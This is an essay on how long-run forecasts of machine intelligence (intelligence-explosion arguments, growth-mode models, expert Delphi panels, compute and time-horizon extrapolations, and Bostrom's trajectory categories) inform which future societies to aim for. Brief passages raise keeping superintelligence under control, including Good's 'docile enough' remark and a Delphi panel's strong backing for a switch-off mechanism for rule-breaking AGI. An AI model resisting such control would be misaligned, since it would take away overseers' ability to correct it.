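# How long-run projections of machine intelligence bear on which future societies to aim for

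## From forecasts about machines to choices about society

Machine intelligence is intelligence of any level in artificial systems, however people build them. Researchers in philosophy, economics, computer science and other fields project how it may develop over the coming decades and centuries. Some of them use these projections to judge what kind of future society is worth working toward now. This practice has roots in futures studies, an academic field since the 1960s, and in philosophical work on human extinction and the distant future. It involves factual questions about what machines will be able to do and how that would affect work, government and population. It also involves questions of value, since people who agree on every forecast may still want different societies.

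The dispute over the pace of AI in late 2026 shows how forecasts about machines bear on choices about society. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes two concerns in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so delay would mean more deaths, but he also thinks it reckless to build the technology too fast. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a slower pace instead. Anthropic delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

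Eli Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants much more in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that making the danger very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects that only an international agreement would be enough, and he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time for one. Someone who expected the safety problem to be solved in a year or two would have little reason to go that far.

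Whose lives one counts can also change the answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first compares launching superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) at once with never launching it, and asks only which choice gives people now alive the longer expected life. Without it, he supposes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an expectation of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

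(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. The result leans heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same formula would put the limit at 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

When Bostrom lets the launch date vary and assumes that safety work lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. This analysis leaves out people not yet born. He notes that on an impersonal view, which also counts possible future generations, very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

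The methods used to slow AI would also shape society. Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026) reports that when AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause, entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Some AI companies now defend limits by appealing to the kind of society they hope for. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, arguing that its builders must choose "the kind of world we want to build".

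### The terms

Machine intelligence includes the systems that companies now train on large bodies of data. It would also include emulated brains, which Bostrom (2009) calls uploads in *The Future of Humanity*. To make an upload, engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and run it as software on a powerful computer.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Some writers use a stricter definition. Fortune (2025) describes AGI as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task that a human can, and a forecaster who adopts that definition should expect AGI to arrive later. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote of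 an "ultraintelligent machine".

A projection is a reasoned account of how a development would continue over decades or longer under stated assumptions. Bostrom gives a simple example from 2007, in which the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100 if its economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half century. He can make this projection without believing that growth will continue. A forecast attaches a probability or a date to a stated event, so its author is committed to a view about what will happen. Good made a forecast when he judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong.

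A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future. Planners can use a scenario to test their plans even if they think it quite unlikely. A trajectory is a civilization's whole path through time. Steering means acting now to change how likely different long-term futures are.

### Possible, probable and preferable futures

Early futurologists hoped for a science of prediction. By the 1960s, many of their successors doubted that there was a single predictable future. In 1968, Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation conceded that many futures were possible and that people could shape them. The field has since distinguished between possible, probable and preferable futures.

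A future is possible if nothing known rules it out, probable if the evidence makes it likely, and preferable if somebody has reason to want it. Bostrom, for instance, groups humanity's possible long-run futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and a "posthuman" condition. Physics and neuroscience bear on whether a world populated largely by emulated brains could exist. Its probability also depends on costs, rival technologies and law. Whether it would be a good world depends partly on whether the emulations would be conscious, and partly on moral questions that cannot be answered by extrapolating trends.

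Claims about which futures are possible, likely, or worth aiming for are easy to confuse. Showing that a future is possible does not show that it is likely, and a likely future may be one that nobody should aim for. An improbable future can still deserve effort if the effort would raise its chances enough. The target also need not be a finished society. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

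Research on all of these questions together, and on what people should work on first, is often called macrostrategy. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the word for a loose set of efforts to find neglected issues, rank the known ones and develop theories about what future to aim for. Probably only dozens of people do such work full time on questions relevant to AI. The guide's clearest example of an organisation doing it is the research group Forethought. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, which did much of the earlier work, have both closed.

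80,000 Hours credits the field with a record of influence. Carl Shulman and Bostrom were early in asking whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and Anthropic now has the question on its agenda. Toby Ord, who wrote a book on existential risk, went on to advise the office of the UN Secretary-General. These cases show that people took up the ideas, but they don't show whether the projections behind them were right. The guide acknowledges that this is hard to find out because many of the AI systems and political dynamics in question do not exist yet, and there are few historical precedents. It also considers the case for waiting until there is more information and better AI to help with the reasoning, but concludes that at least some people should be looking ahead now because nobody knows which risks will turn out to be most urgent.

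### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the reasoning that leads from projections of machine intelligence to a choice among societies needs six premises:

1. People can foresee some long-run facts about machine intelligence.
2. The change may come soon enough for people now alive to affect it.
3. The change would reshape society.
4. Some of its results would last.
5. The results that could last differ greatly in value.
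6. Present actions can predictably shift which of those results comes about.

If all six hold, people have reason to work now to steer towards some long-run societies and away from others, using the projections as a guide. This conclusion leaves open which society to aim for and how much effort steering deserves compared with other good causes.

What remains to be done depends on which premise fails. If nobody can foresee anything relevant, people can at most try to make society sturdier in general. If the change is centuries off, the task passes largely to later generations, who will know more about it. (Fortune reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought in January 2025 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.) If machine intelligence would leave society much as it is, ordinary regulation will do, as it does for other industries.

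If machine intelligence upends society but its effects fade after a few generations, the people who live through the upheaval could still gain or suffer enormously. That would be reason enough to act, but it would have little to do with the far future. Much the same holds if the possible lasting outcomes are about equally good, because the transition would still matter but it would make little difference which outcome followed.

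Someone can accept the first five premises and still doubt the sixth, because a great deal may be at stake even when nobody can tell which action would help. A pause in AI development might give safety researchers more time, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead. Bostrom warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good. Under that uncertainty, the sensible course is to learn more and keep options open.

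Foreseeing the future is also in some tension with being able to change it. Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide (the "Technological Completion Conjecture"). He compares research to pouring sand into a box. How one pours determines where the piles rise first, but with enough sand the whole box fills.

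If the conjecture is true, it supports the first premise, because physics and engineering can then give some idea of which capabilities will eventually exist. It also narrows the sixth, because only ending research could permanently prevent a capability. People could still influence the order in which technologies arrive and the laws and customs surrounding their use. Bostrom thinks the results may depend on these things, and that they are often hard to predict. The conjecture could also be false. Some capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or require research that nobody ever pursues.

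The premises are matters of degree, and doubts about them add up. If, for illustration, each has a probability of 80% given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% each, it is about 53%. So an argument with six plausible steps can have a conclusion that is more likely wrong than right. A one-in-four chance of affecting the whole future could still justify a good deal of work on steering it, but it would be a mistake to present the conclusion as settled.

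### Whether preparation needs prediction

Some critics reject the argument's first step, saying that societies can prepare for new technology without foreseeing what it will do. The standard statement of this view is *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*, a paper that the science policy scholars Crow and Sarewitz gave at a US government workshop in September 2000.

Crow and Sarewitz asked why American research policy took so little account of what new technologies do to people. They partly blamed a common belief that because nobody can predict the future of science or innovation, nobody can prepare for it. They call this belief "irrelevant". They argue that preparation requires a foundation of knowledge, a capacity to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and institutions resilient enough to adapt in time. They consider it impossible to predict the effects of nanotechnology,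 the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules.

The history of nineteenth-century England supports Crow and Sarewitz's complaint. The country failed to develop effective policies for the rapid move from farm to factory, and its workers faced unemployment, a new kind of misfortune. Crow and Sarewitz liken such episodes to billiards, where an innovation strikes one part of society, which reacts and strikes another. They would prefer something closer to an ecosystem, in which research and society keep adjusting to each other.

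Bostrom replies that everything on their list relies on prediction. Learning from experience helps only if past lessons will apply to future cases. Watching the present is useless unless it reveals trends that will continue, and whoever designs a resilient institution has to guess what it will need to withstand. He grants that flexible plans and quick reactions are often wise, but thinks they are only part of the answer, because there may be traps that people can avoid only by foreseeing them. He also argues that predictability comes in degrees, and that people already know something about the future if they can rule out a single scenario or show that one set of probabilities is more reasonable than another.

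He adds that the distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future. For example, we may have no idea where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but know that she will have arrived within five hours.

Crow and Sarewitz say only that preparation does not require *accurate* prediction. Bostrom quotes their paper but attributes to them the more extreme view that predictability is irrelevant, when they apply that word to the step from "we cannot predict" to "we cannot prepare". They also make a fair number of predictions themselves. They reason that better medical sensors could let insurers tell in advance who will fall ill, and so undermine the sharing of risk on which insurance depends. They ask whether military robots might one day make it safer to be a soldier than a civilian in wartime. They call these simple extrapolations of current trends, and they propose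 case histories of earlier technologies partly to anticipate the likely course of social change.

So the two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests, and others facing the same problem reached a similar position. At a US National Nanotechnology Initiative workshop in December 2003, participants disagreed about whether anyone could predict nanotechnology's advances or its effects on society. But they generally agreed that the government should fund research into the possible effects that researchers could identify.

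The traveller example refutes the general claim that the further future is always harder to predict, but each particular long-run prediction still needs support of its own. The traveller's arrival is predictable because she has a destination and a means of getting there. In Bostrom's own example, the distant future that cosmologists study, physical law makes prediction possible, and the completion conjecture might do the same for technical capabilities. It is hard to name anything comparable for political institutions or moral attitudes, which matter a great deal to the choice of a society.

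People still disagree about how far a society can rely on reacting to problems instead of foreseeing them. Reacting works tolerably well when a society can correct its mistakes. Industrial countries, for example, built safety nets for the unemployed after unemployment had appeared, though people who lost their jobs before then suffered greatly. Reacting works badly when the first mistake is permanent or when change happens faster than institutions can respond. Whether machine intelligence is such a case depends on how fast it develops and whether its effects would last, and nobody can judge either without making a prediction.

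## How futures research builds long-run pictures of machine intelligence

To project the long-run development of machine intelligence, some researchers extend a curve of past progress or look for a pattern in the whole of economic history. Others question experts, write scenarios, or work out from physics what engineers could one day build. These methods give different kinds of results. Extending a growth curve can yield a date, for instance, while a calculation from physics can at most show that something is possible. Many of these projections go back to a short argument from the 1960s about machines that design machines.

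### The intelligence explosion and its dates

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

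Good also considered whether anyone would pay for an ultraintelligent machine. A speaker on British television had said in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he guessed that doubling the cost could make it ultraintelligent. An economist had valued J. M. Keynes at £100,000 million or more to the world. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, though he was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

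His predicted date, before the end of the twentieth century, was wrong, but his technical guesses were better. He expected a very large artificial neural network that worked in parallel, had high linguistic ability and learned partly from positive and negative reinforcement, which is a fair description of today's leading AI systems. (He also thought tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.) So someone can foresee a technology's general design and still misjudge its arrival by decades.

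In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) took up the argument with a new date, predicting that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He used the word "singularity" for the point at which our existing models of the future stop working. AI enthusiasts had already been promising results in thirty years for thirty years, so he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, but his range extends to 2030.

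Vinge's argument relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but nobody knew how much hardware a mind needs. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume, in which case the machines of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. Vinge expected that, if he was wrong, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. Computers kept improving, which removes one reason for doubt but doesn't show that enough hardware produces a mind.

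### Extending a curve

In a 2005 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted progress in computing, communications and biotechnology, and found exponential growth in each field, with a doubling time of typically a couple of years. He extended the curves and projected a singularity around 2045. Bostrom notes that Kurzweil expects general technological progress to accelerate steadily, whereas Vinge thought the change might come almost overnight.

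Bostrom makes three criticisms of Kurzweil's extrapolation. First, the trends may not last another four decades. Second, Kurzweil chose fast-growing fields, when many others move much more slowly. Third, economic growth might be a fairer index, because it weights every productive innovation by its economic importance, and the world economy takes about 20 years to double. The choice of index matters because, over 40 years, something that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold, compared with fourfold for something that doubles every 20 years.

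The remaining criticism is that if technological progress is exponential, it must be vastly faster now than it was long ago, and Bostrom finds it far from clear that it is. The historian Vaclav Smil considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history. If the pace of innovation had doubled every 20 years since then, it would have been about 64 times higher when Kurzweil wrote.

The objection about chosen fields seems the most damaging to the date, because nobody has an accepted way to convert computing power into social change. It is less damaging to a narrower forecast about machines, since AI depends on computing more than most technologies do. Bostrom also observes that the expected date of the singularity had moved back by roughly one year every year. Good placed it at most 35 years ahead, Vinge 30 and Kurzweil 40. The evidence is thin, since it comes from three authors with somewhat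 different events in mind, but the pattern is a reason to ask what has changed since the last date whenever someone proposes a new one.

### Eras of economic growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson looked at economic growth over a much longer period, two million years. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so he started with estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long had based them on population figures, using the fact that income per person stayed near subsistence for most of history. Hanson replaced the oldest estimates with newer ones, which gave him 54 data points.

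He treated history as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate, and combined the output of an older mode of growth, *x*, with that of a newer one, *y*, using the formula

*C* = (*xᵃ* + *yᵃ*)^(1/*a*).

The number *a* controls how sharply the newer mode takes over. If *a* is 1, the two outputs simply add up. A higher value makes the change more abrupt, as one would expect when farmers and hunters compete for the same land. A value near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit had three modes:

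| Mode | Doubling time of world output | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The world economy grew almost 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and more than 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson added an earlier process, the growth of the largest animal brains, which was about 150 times slower than growth under hunting. If the next mode of growth is faster by one of these three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He admits that it is hard to see in detail how an economy could grow so fast, but mentions computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause.

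The timing is much less certain. If industry had multiplied output only as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075, and comparisons with brain growth give 2072 or 2120. Hanson also tested his models on figures that stop at 1900. Output grew 37-fold by 2000. A simpler model, which adds up four exponentials, predicted 35-fold growth, while the three-mode model predicted only 22-fold. Hanson still prefers the three-mode model, and his estimate of about two weeks for the next doubling time comes from it. The simpler model allows anything from under three weeks to four years.

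Another reason to doubt the fit is that it implies faster growth than the world economy has achieved. When two modes contribute equally, the formula makes the economy's growth rate the average of their two rates. That gives about 5.5% a year for 2020, or a doubling time of 12 to 13 years.

Hanson's estimates also changed with the data and the method. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he described it as "measured in days, not years". In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he reasoned from investment supply and demand and thought the switch to fast growth might be a century and a half away.

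Past growth may instead have been one continuous acceleration, without separate modes. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Hanson recalls that such work became an infamous warning against taking a model too literally. His own best curve of this type reaches infinity in 2004 and fits the data much worse than his separate modes do. *A note on historical economic growth* allows for both readings, and notes that only separate modes raise the question of whether another, faster one might follow.

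Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* uses the record more modestly, in an argument from ignorance that relies on neither curve: growth has sped up greatly over history, nobody fully understands why, and so a further speed-up deserves some probability. Three or four eras are enough to make much faster growth hard to dismiss, but too few to predict when it would happen.

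### Expert panels and scenarios

When there is no trend to extend, researchers can ask experts. RAND, an American research organisation, devised the Delphi method for this in the late 1940s. Gordon and Helmer (1964) used it in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* to look up to 50 years ahead. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered, and about half of those worked for RAND or advised it. Six panels received four questionnaires each, roughly two months apart. After each round, the organisers sent out a summary of the answers and invited everyone to reconsider. The members did not debate face to face, so a persuasive speaker could not sway the others and nobody had to back down in public.

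Panel members estimated how likely each possible invention was to arrive in successive periods. Gordon and Helmer then worked out the year by which each person gave it even odds. The median year for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, and this was one of just 10 items out of 49 on which Gordon and Helmer found reasonable agreement. For drugs that control personality, the median moved from 2050 to 2000 in a single round, but they had reworded the question between rounds and couldn't tell how much of the change this caused. They also conceded that such a study cannot uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

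*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) reviews the experts' predictions. They correctly foresaw artificial organs and automatic translation, but they expected the world to reach 8 billion people in 2100, and it already had 7.8 billion in 2020. One panel member predicted that armies would control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground. Bauman picked out striking cases, so the article doesn't measure the predictions' overall accuracy. The method is a good way to find out what experts believe and why, but their agreement is weak evidence when they all lack the same knowledge.

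The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, has applied the Delphi method to AGI. Its first phase put 22 questions to 55 experts. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) describes the second phase, an online Delphi in which participants could return as often as they liked to read comments and revise their answers. The study defined AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems about as well as people or better. Of the 338 people who signed in, 229 answered at least one question.

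Most of the questions were about what rules and institutions AGI would need, and few were about what would happen. The most popular proposal was a way for people, or an automatic system, to switch off an AGI that breaks its operating rules; 70% of participants rated it nine or ten out of ten. Five models of global governance did much less well, with between 41% and 51% of participants expecting each to be highly effective. The ranking of these five models means little, because even a random sample of 229 people would have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, and these participants had volunteered.

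In *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the organisation defends its broad panels by arguing that governance will fail if only a few experts and powerful states design it. That is a good reason to consult widely about rules, but a weaker one for trusting a broad panel's predictions of what the machines will be able to do.

The third phase turned the material into scenarios. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) contains five, which run to 2035. A follow-up project, *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035*, is to explore what new social structures AGI might make possible, which is closer to choosing a future than to forecasting one. Jerome Glenn, who leads The Millennium Project, says "there may be no second chance" if people get the "initial conditions" of AGI wrong.

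In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) built another set of five scenarios by consulting experts, identifying the main uncertainties and combining different answers to them into consistent stories. The scenarios differ on two main variables, one of which is whether AI systems that do AI research make capabilities grow rapidly. The Centre for Future Generations, where they work, calls the scenarios "not predictive". Readers cannot infer probabilities from such a set, since five scenarios do not each have a one-in-five chance and the actual future may resemble none of them.

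### What physics permits

Another approach is to study what engineers could build at all, without predicting when. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this "theoretical applied science" or "exploratory engineering". *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". His example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed, long before anyone could build a space rocket, that rockets could take people beyond the Earth.

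*Theoretical Applied Science* (Szabo, 1994) describes a method that starts from mature, well-tested laws of physics, designs a machine with generous safety margins, and uses calculation or computer simulation to check that it would work. The result is a claim about what can happen, not what will. The method excludes wormholes because the physics behind them is too new, and dramatic improvements in long-range weather forecasting because they would need a scientific theory that nobody has. This helps explain why the RAND panel had so little basis for agreeing that reliable weather forecasts would arrive by 1975.

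By the same standard, the method covers only part of machine intelligence. Physics can set limits on a computer's speed and energy use, but there is no theory of intelligence mature enough to calculate whether a given design would think. The method applies better to emulated brains, since they would copy something that already works. Bostrom describes a trade-off in which sharper scans and more powerful computers reduce the amount of neuroscience engineers need. Yet nobody knows how much they would still need, and the argument assumes that a computer can in principle be as intelligent as a brain. Even in nanotechnology, where researchers have done a good deal of such work, he found no consensus on what was feasible.

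We can predict little from what is possible unless people eventually do it. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is that if research continues, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology makes possible. Neglecting a field only delays the capabilities it would produce, because researchers may reach them by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort.

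The conjecture applies only if humanity survives and research does not stop for good. Even then, some technology might prove too hard to develop, or people might never pursue it and find no other way to the same capability. The conjecture is also difficult to test because it has no deadline. A capability that people still lack after a thousand years might arrive later.

The conjecture is about capabilities because their uses are much harder to foresee. Bostrom notes that having a capability does not mean using it in a particular way, or at all. Several countries have been able to destroy cities with nuclear weapons for decades, but none has done so since 1945. Someone could therefore accept the conjecture and expect machines that far surpass people without knowing who would control them or whose interests they would serve, which people can still influence.

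Vinge reached a similar position from a less cautious starting point. He thought that if the singularity could happen, it would, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage. But he believed people could still set the initial conditions in ways that led to less harmful outcomes. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where it may not be clear which nudge is right.

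### Sorting the possible futures

Bostrom sorts humanity's long-run prospects into four types. In extinction, humanity dies out without any meaningful successor. In recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and recovers. In a plateau, development levels off at or somewhat above its present level. A posthuman condition is a radical change in human life, for example in life expectancy, population size or people's control over their experiences. It does not require altering human biology.

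Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, also have four types. Civilization may stay broadly as it is (status quo), suffer great harm from one or more events (catastrophe), take a fundamentally different course after a radical breakthrough (technological transformation), or expand beyond the Earth (astronomical). The two schemes overlap, but they do not match:

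| Possible future | Bostrom | Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster kills everyone | Extinction | Catastrophe |
| Civilization collapses and recovers without end | Recurrent collapse | Catastrophe |
| Technology advances for a while, then stalls for good | Plateau | Status quo, if life stays broadly similar |
| Machine intelligence transforms life, but only on Earth | Posthumanity | Technological transformation |
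| Civilization spreads to other stars | Posthumanity, in all likelihood | Astronomical |

Bostrom cares mainly about where development ends up, so he has no separate category for a single collapse from which civilization recovers. He classifies that future by what the recovered civilization does next. Baum and colleagues give such a disaster its own category, and they separate changes in how people live from changes in where they live. Their scheme is more useful for studying whether space settlement matters apart from AI.

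Neither scheme ranks the futures by value. A posthuman world could be wonderful or dreadful, and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow might count as a plateau. Bostrom says such a tyranny, if horrible enough, would be an existential disaster even though humanity survived.

Both works conclude that present conditions are unlikely to last into the distant future. Baum and colleagues stress long-term astronomical processes, which would eventually force a change even if technology stopped advancing. But these processes are generally very slow, so they are of little use for predicting the next 10,000 years. For that period, the case for change depends on Bostrom's argument about time.

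### How long the present condition could last

Suppose a civilization has a 5% chance each century of leaving its present band of development, either up to a posthuman condition or down to extinction. The chance that it is still in that band after 100 centuries, or 10,000 years, is 0.95^100, which is about 0.6%. It has a 50% chance of having left after about 1,350 years. Bostrom uses this kind of reasoning to argue against recurrent collapse and, with more reservations, against a plateau.

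The 5% is only an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. The result also depends on whether the chance stays the same. Bostrom states that a civilization is certain to leave eventually unless the chance of leaving falls towards zero fast enough. Fast enough means that the chances for all future centuries add up to a finite number.

| Chance of leaving in each century | Still inside after 10,000 years | Still inside forever |
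|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1% every time | 37% | 0% |
| 5%, then 5%/2, 5%/3, 5%/4 and so on | 77% | 0% |
| 5%, then half as much each century | 90% | 90% |

In the third row, the civilization is certain to leave eventually, but it still has a 61% chance of being inside after a million years.

Hanson's growth eras suggest that the chance has been rising, since big transitions have come closer together. It could also fall, for instance if a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers decided to keep things as they were. Bostrom grants that this possibility makes the plateau more likely to last than recurrent collapse. Uncertainty about which case we are in also matters. Someone who gives a 10% probability to a society that never changes again, and 90% to the constant 5%, should put the chance of still being inside after 10,000 years at about 10.5%, not 0.6%.

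The calculation also does not show which way a civilization would leave. If 4 of the 5 percentage points were the risk of extinction, four out of five such civilizations would die out, and the figure would still be 0.6%. Anyone who hopes to steer the future has to change the split between extinction and other ways of leaving, and the length of the stay does not show how to do that.

The most direct objection is that humanity could decide to give up permanently the technologies that lead out of its present condition. Bostrom sees four obstacles. Enough people would have to turn against research that now looks almost unstoppable. A ban would have to bind every country and every underground group. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years. And the means of enforcing it, such as mind control or constant worldwide surveillance, would have to avoid changing human life so deeply that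 the result counted as posthuman.

The last obstacle depends partly on whether a world under total surveillance counts as posthuman or as a plateau. Bostrom suggests here that it might be posthuman, but elsewhere he uses a stable surveillance state as his example of a lasting plateau. If it is a plateau, permanent renunciation is easier to imagine, though hardly more attractive. The other three obstacles are serious, but mainly for a permanent ban. They give no reason to think that a ban could not last for a century or two. If the completion conjecture is true, such a ban would hardly affect where technology ends up, but it could determine which generation has to deal with superintelligence, and under what laws.

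## When machine intelligence is expected, and how past forecasts have done

Recent forecasts of advanced machine intelligence run from 2027 to 2098. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but forecasters are also dating different events. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) divides the arrival of AGI into three stages. First, some AI system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. Then people deploy it in widely used products and at work. Finally, society begins to change, with measurable effects on such things as productivity, employment and national security.

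Long gaps can separate the stages. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after the first factories switched to electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right, because one is dating a capability and the other a change in society. If AI spread at the same pace as electricity and companies began using AGI in 2030, productivity would not rise noticeably until sometime between 2050 and 2070.

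AI may well spread faster than that. Companies can deliver software instantly over the internet, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help deploy itself. But rebuilding a firm's work around a chatbot is harder than trying one.

Which stage matters depends on the decision. An AI that is very good at breaking into computers can do harm before many people have access to it, so security planners need to watch the first stage. Officials who plan job retraining can wait for signs in the labour market.

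### How each method arrives at a date

Surveys of AI researchers are the most quoted source of forecasts. In the best-known series, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then fit a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and merge the curves into one. The published date is the year in which the merged curve reaches 50%, which may not be the year that any respondent had in mind. Analysts must judge how to fit and merge the curves, so the same answers can yield somewhat different dates.

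People who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, which would make their forecasts too early. Sarma and colleagues also mention a "moving horizon," the tendency of past forecasters to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year it was. The evidence for this tendency comes from a small set of predictions.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has repeatedly questioned the same AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" since June 2025, so its organisers can see who has changed their mind. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of its superforecasters ranked in the most accurate 2% in at least one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They earned that rank mainly on geopolitical questions, and skill at those may not carry over to forecasting a technology that could be decades away.

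On platforms such as Metaculus, large numbers of people forecast the same event and earn points or money for accuracy. Their combined date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. To make the outcome checkable, the platforms define AGI by a few specific achievements. These are easier to reach than AGI in the full sense, so the dates tend to be too early. Real-money markets are also vulnerable to manipulation, because few people want to tie up money for decades and a wealthy trader could therefore move the price.

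Crowd forecasting platforms have a short record on AI. Open Philanthropy (2023), a funder now called Coefficient Giving, examined 111 Metaculus questions about AI, 69 of which had clear answers by then. It also cites an earlier analysis of 64 questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Most of this evidence concerns events a few years ahead, so it can't show how good the crowd is at forecasting 2050.

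The most influential compute-based model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, uses estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to gauge how much computation an AGI might need. It then projects when developers will have that much. Cotra's median date for AGI was around 2050. Analysts who later put newer trends into models of this kind got dates around 2030.

Estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and how much this affects a forecast depends on how fast computing power grows. Suppose matching the brain takes a thousand times more computation than estimated. If the computation available for training a model grows fourfold each year, as it roughly has for the largest models, the forecast date is five years too early. If it doubles every two years, the date is 20 years too early. Nobody has shown that a machine with the brain's computing power would also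 have its intelligence, and Vinge's argument already had this weakness.

The last method extends a measured trend in what AI can do. METR, which evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long a skilled person needs for each. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR put it at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. At that rate, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week after three more doublings, or 21 months, around August 2027. If it doubled every four months instead, this would take one year.

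This kind of extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Developers may also tune their models to what the tests measure, which would make scores rise faster than general ability.

Sarma and colleagues think it is significant that surveys, markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. The agreement would be more significant if the methods were independent, but researchers who answer surveys and people who bet on Metaculus see the same new models and read many of the same forecasts, so they may share mistakes.

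### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which the institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as an AI system on sale to customers that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90% of colleagues. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

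The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80%. Panellists then gave a year, assuming this happens. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

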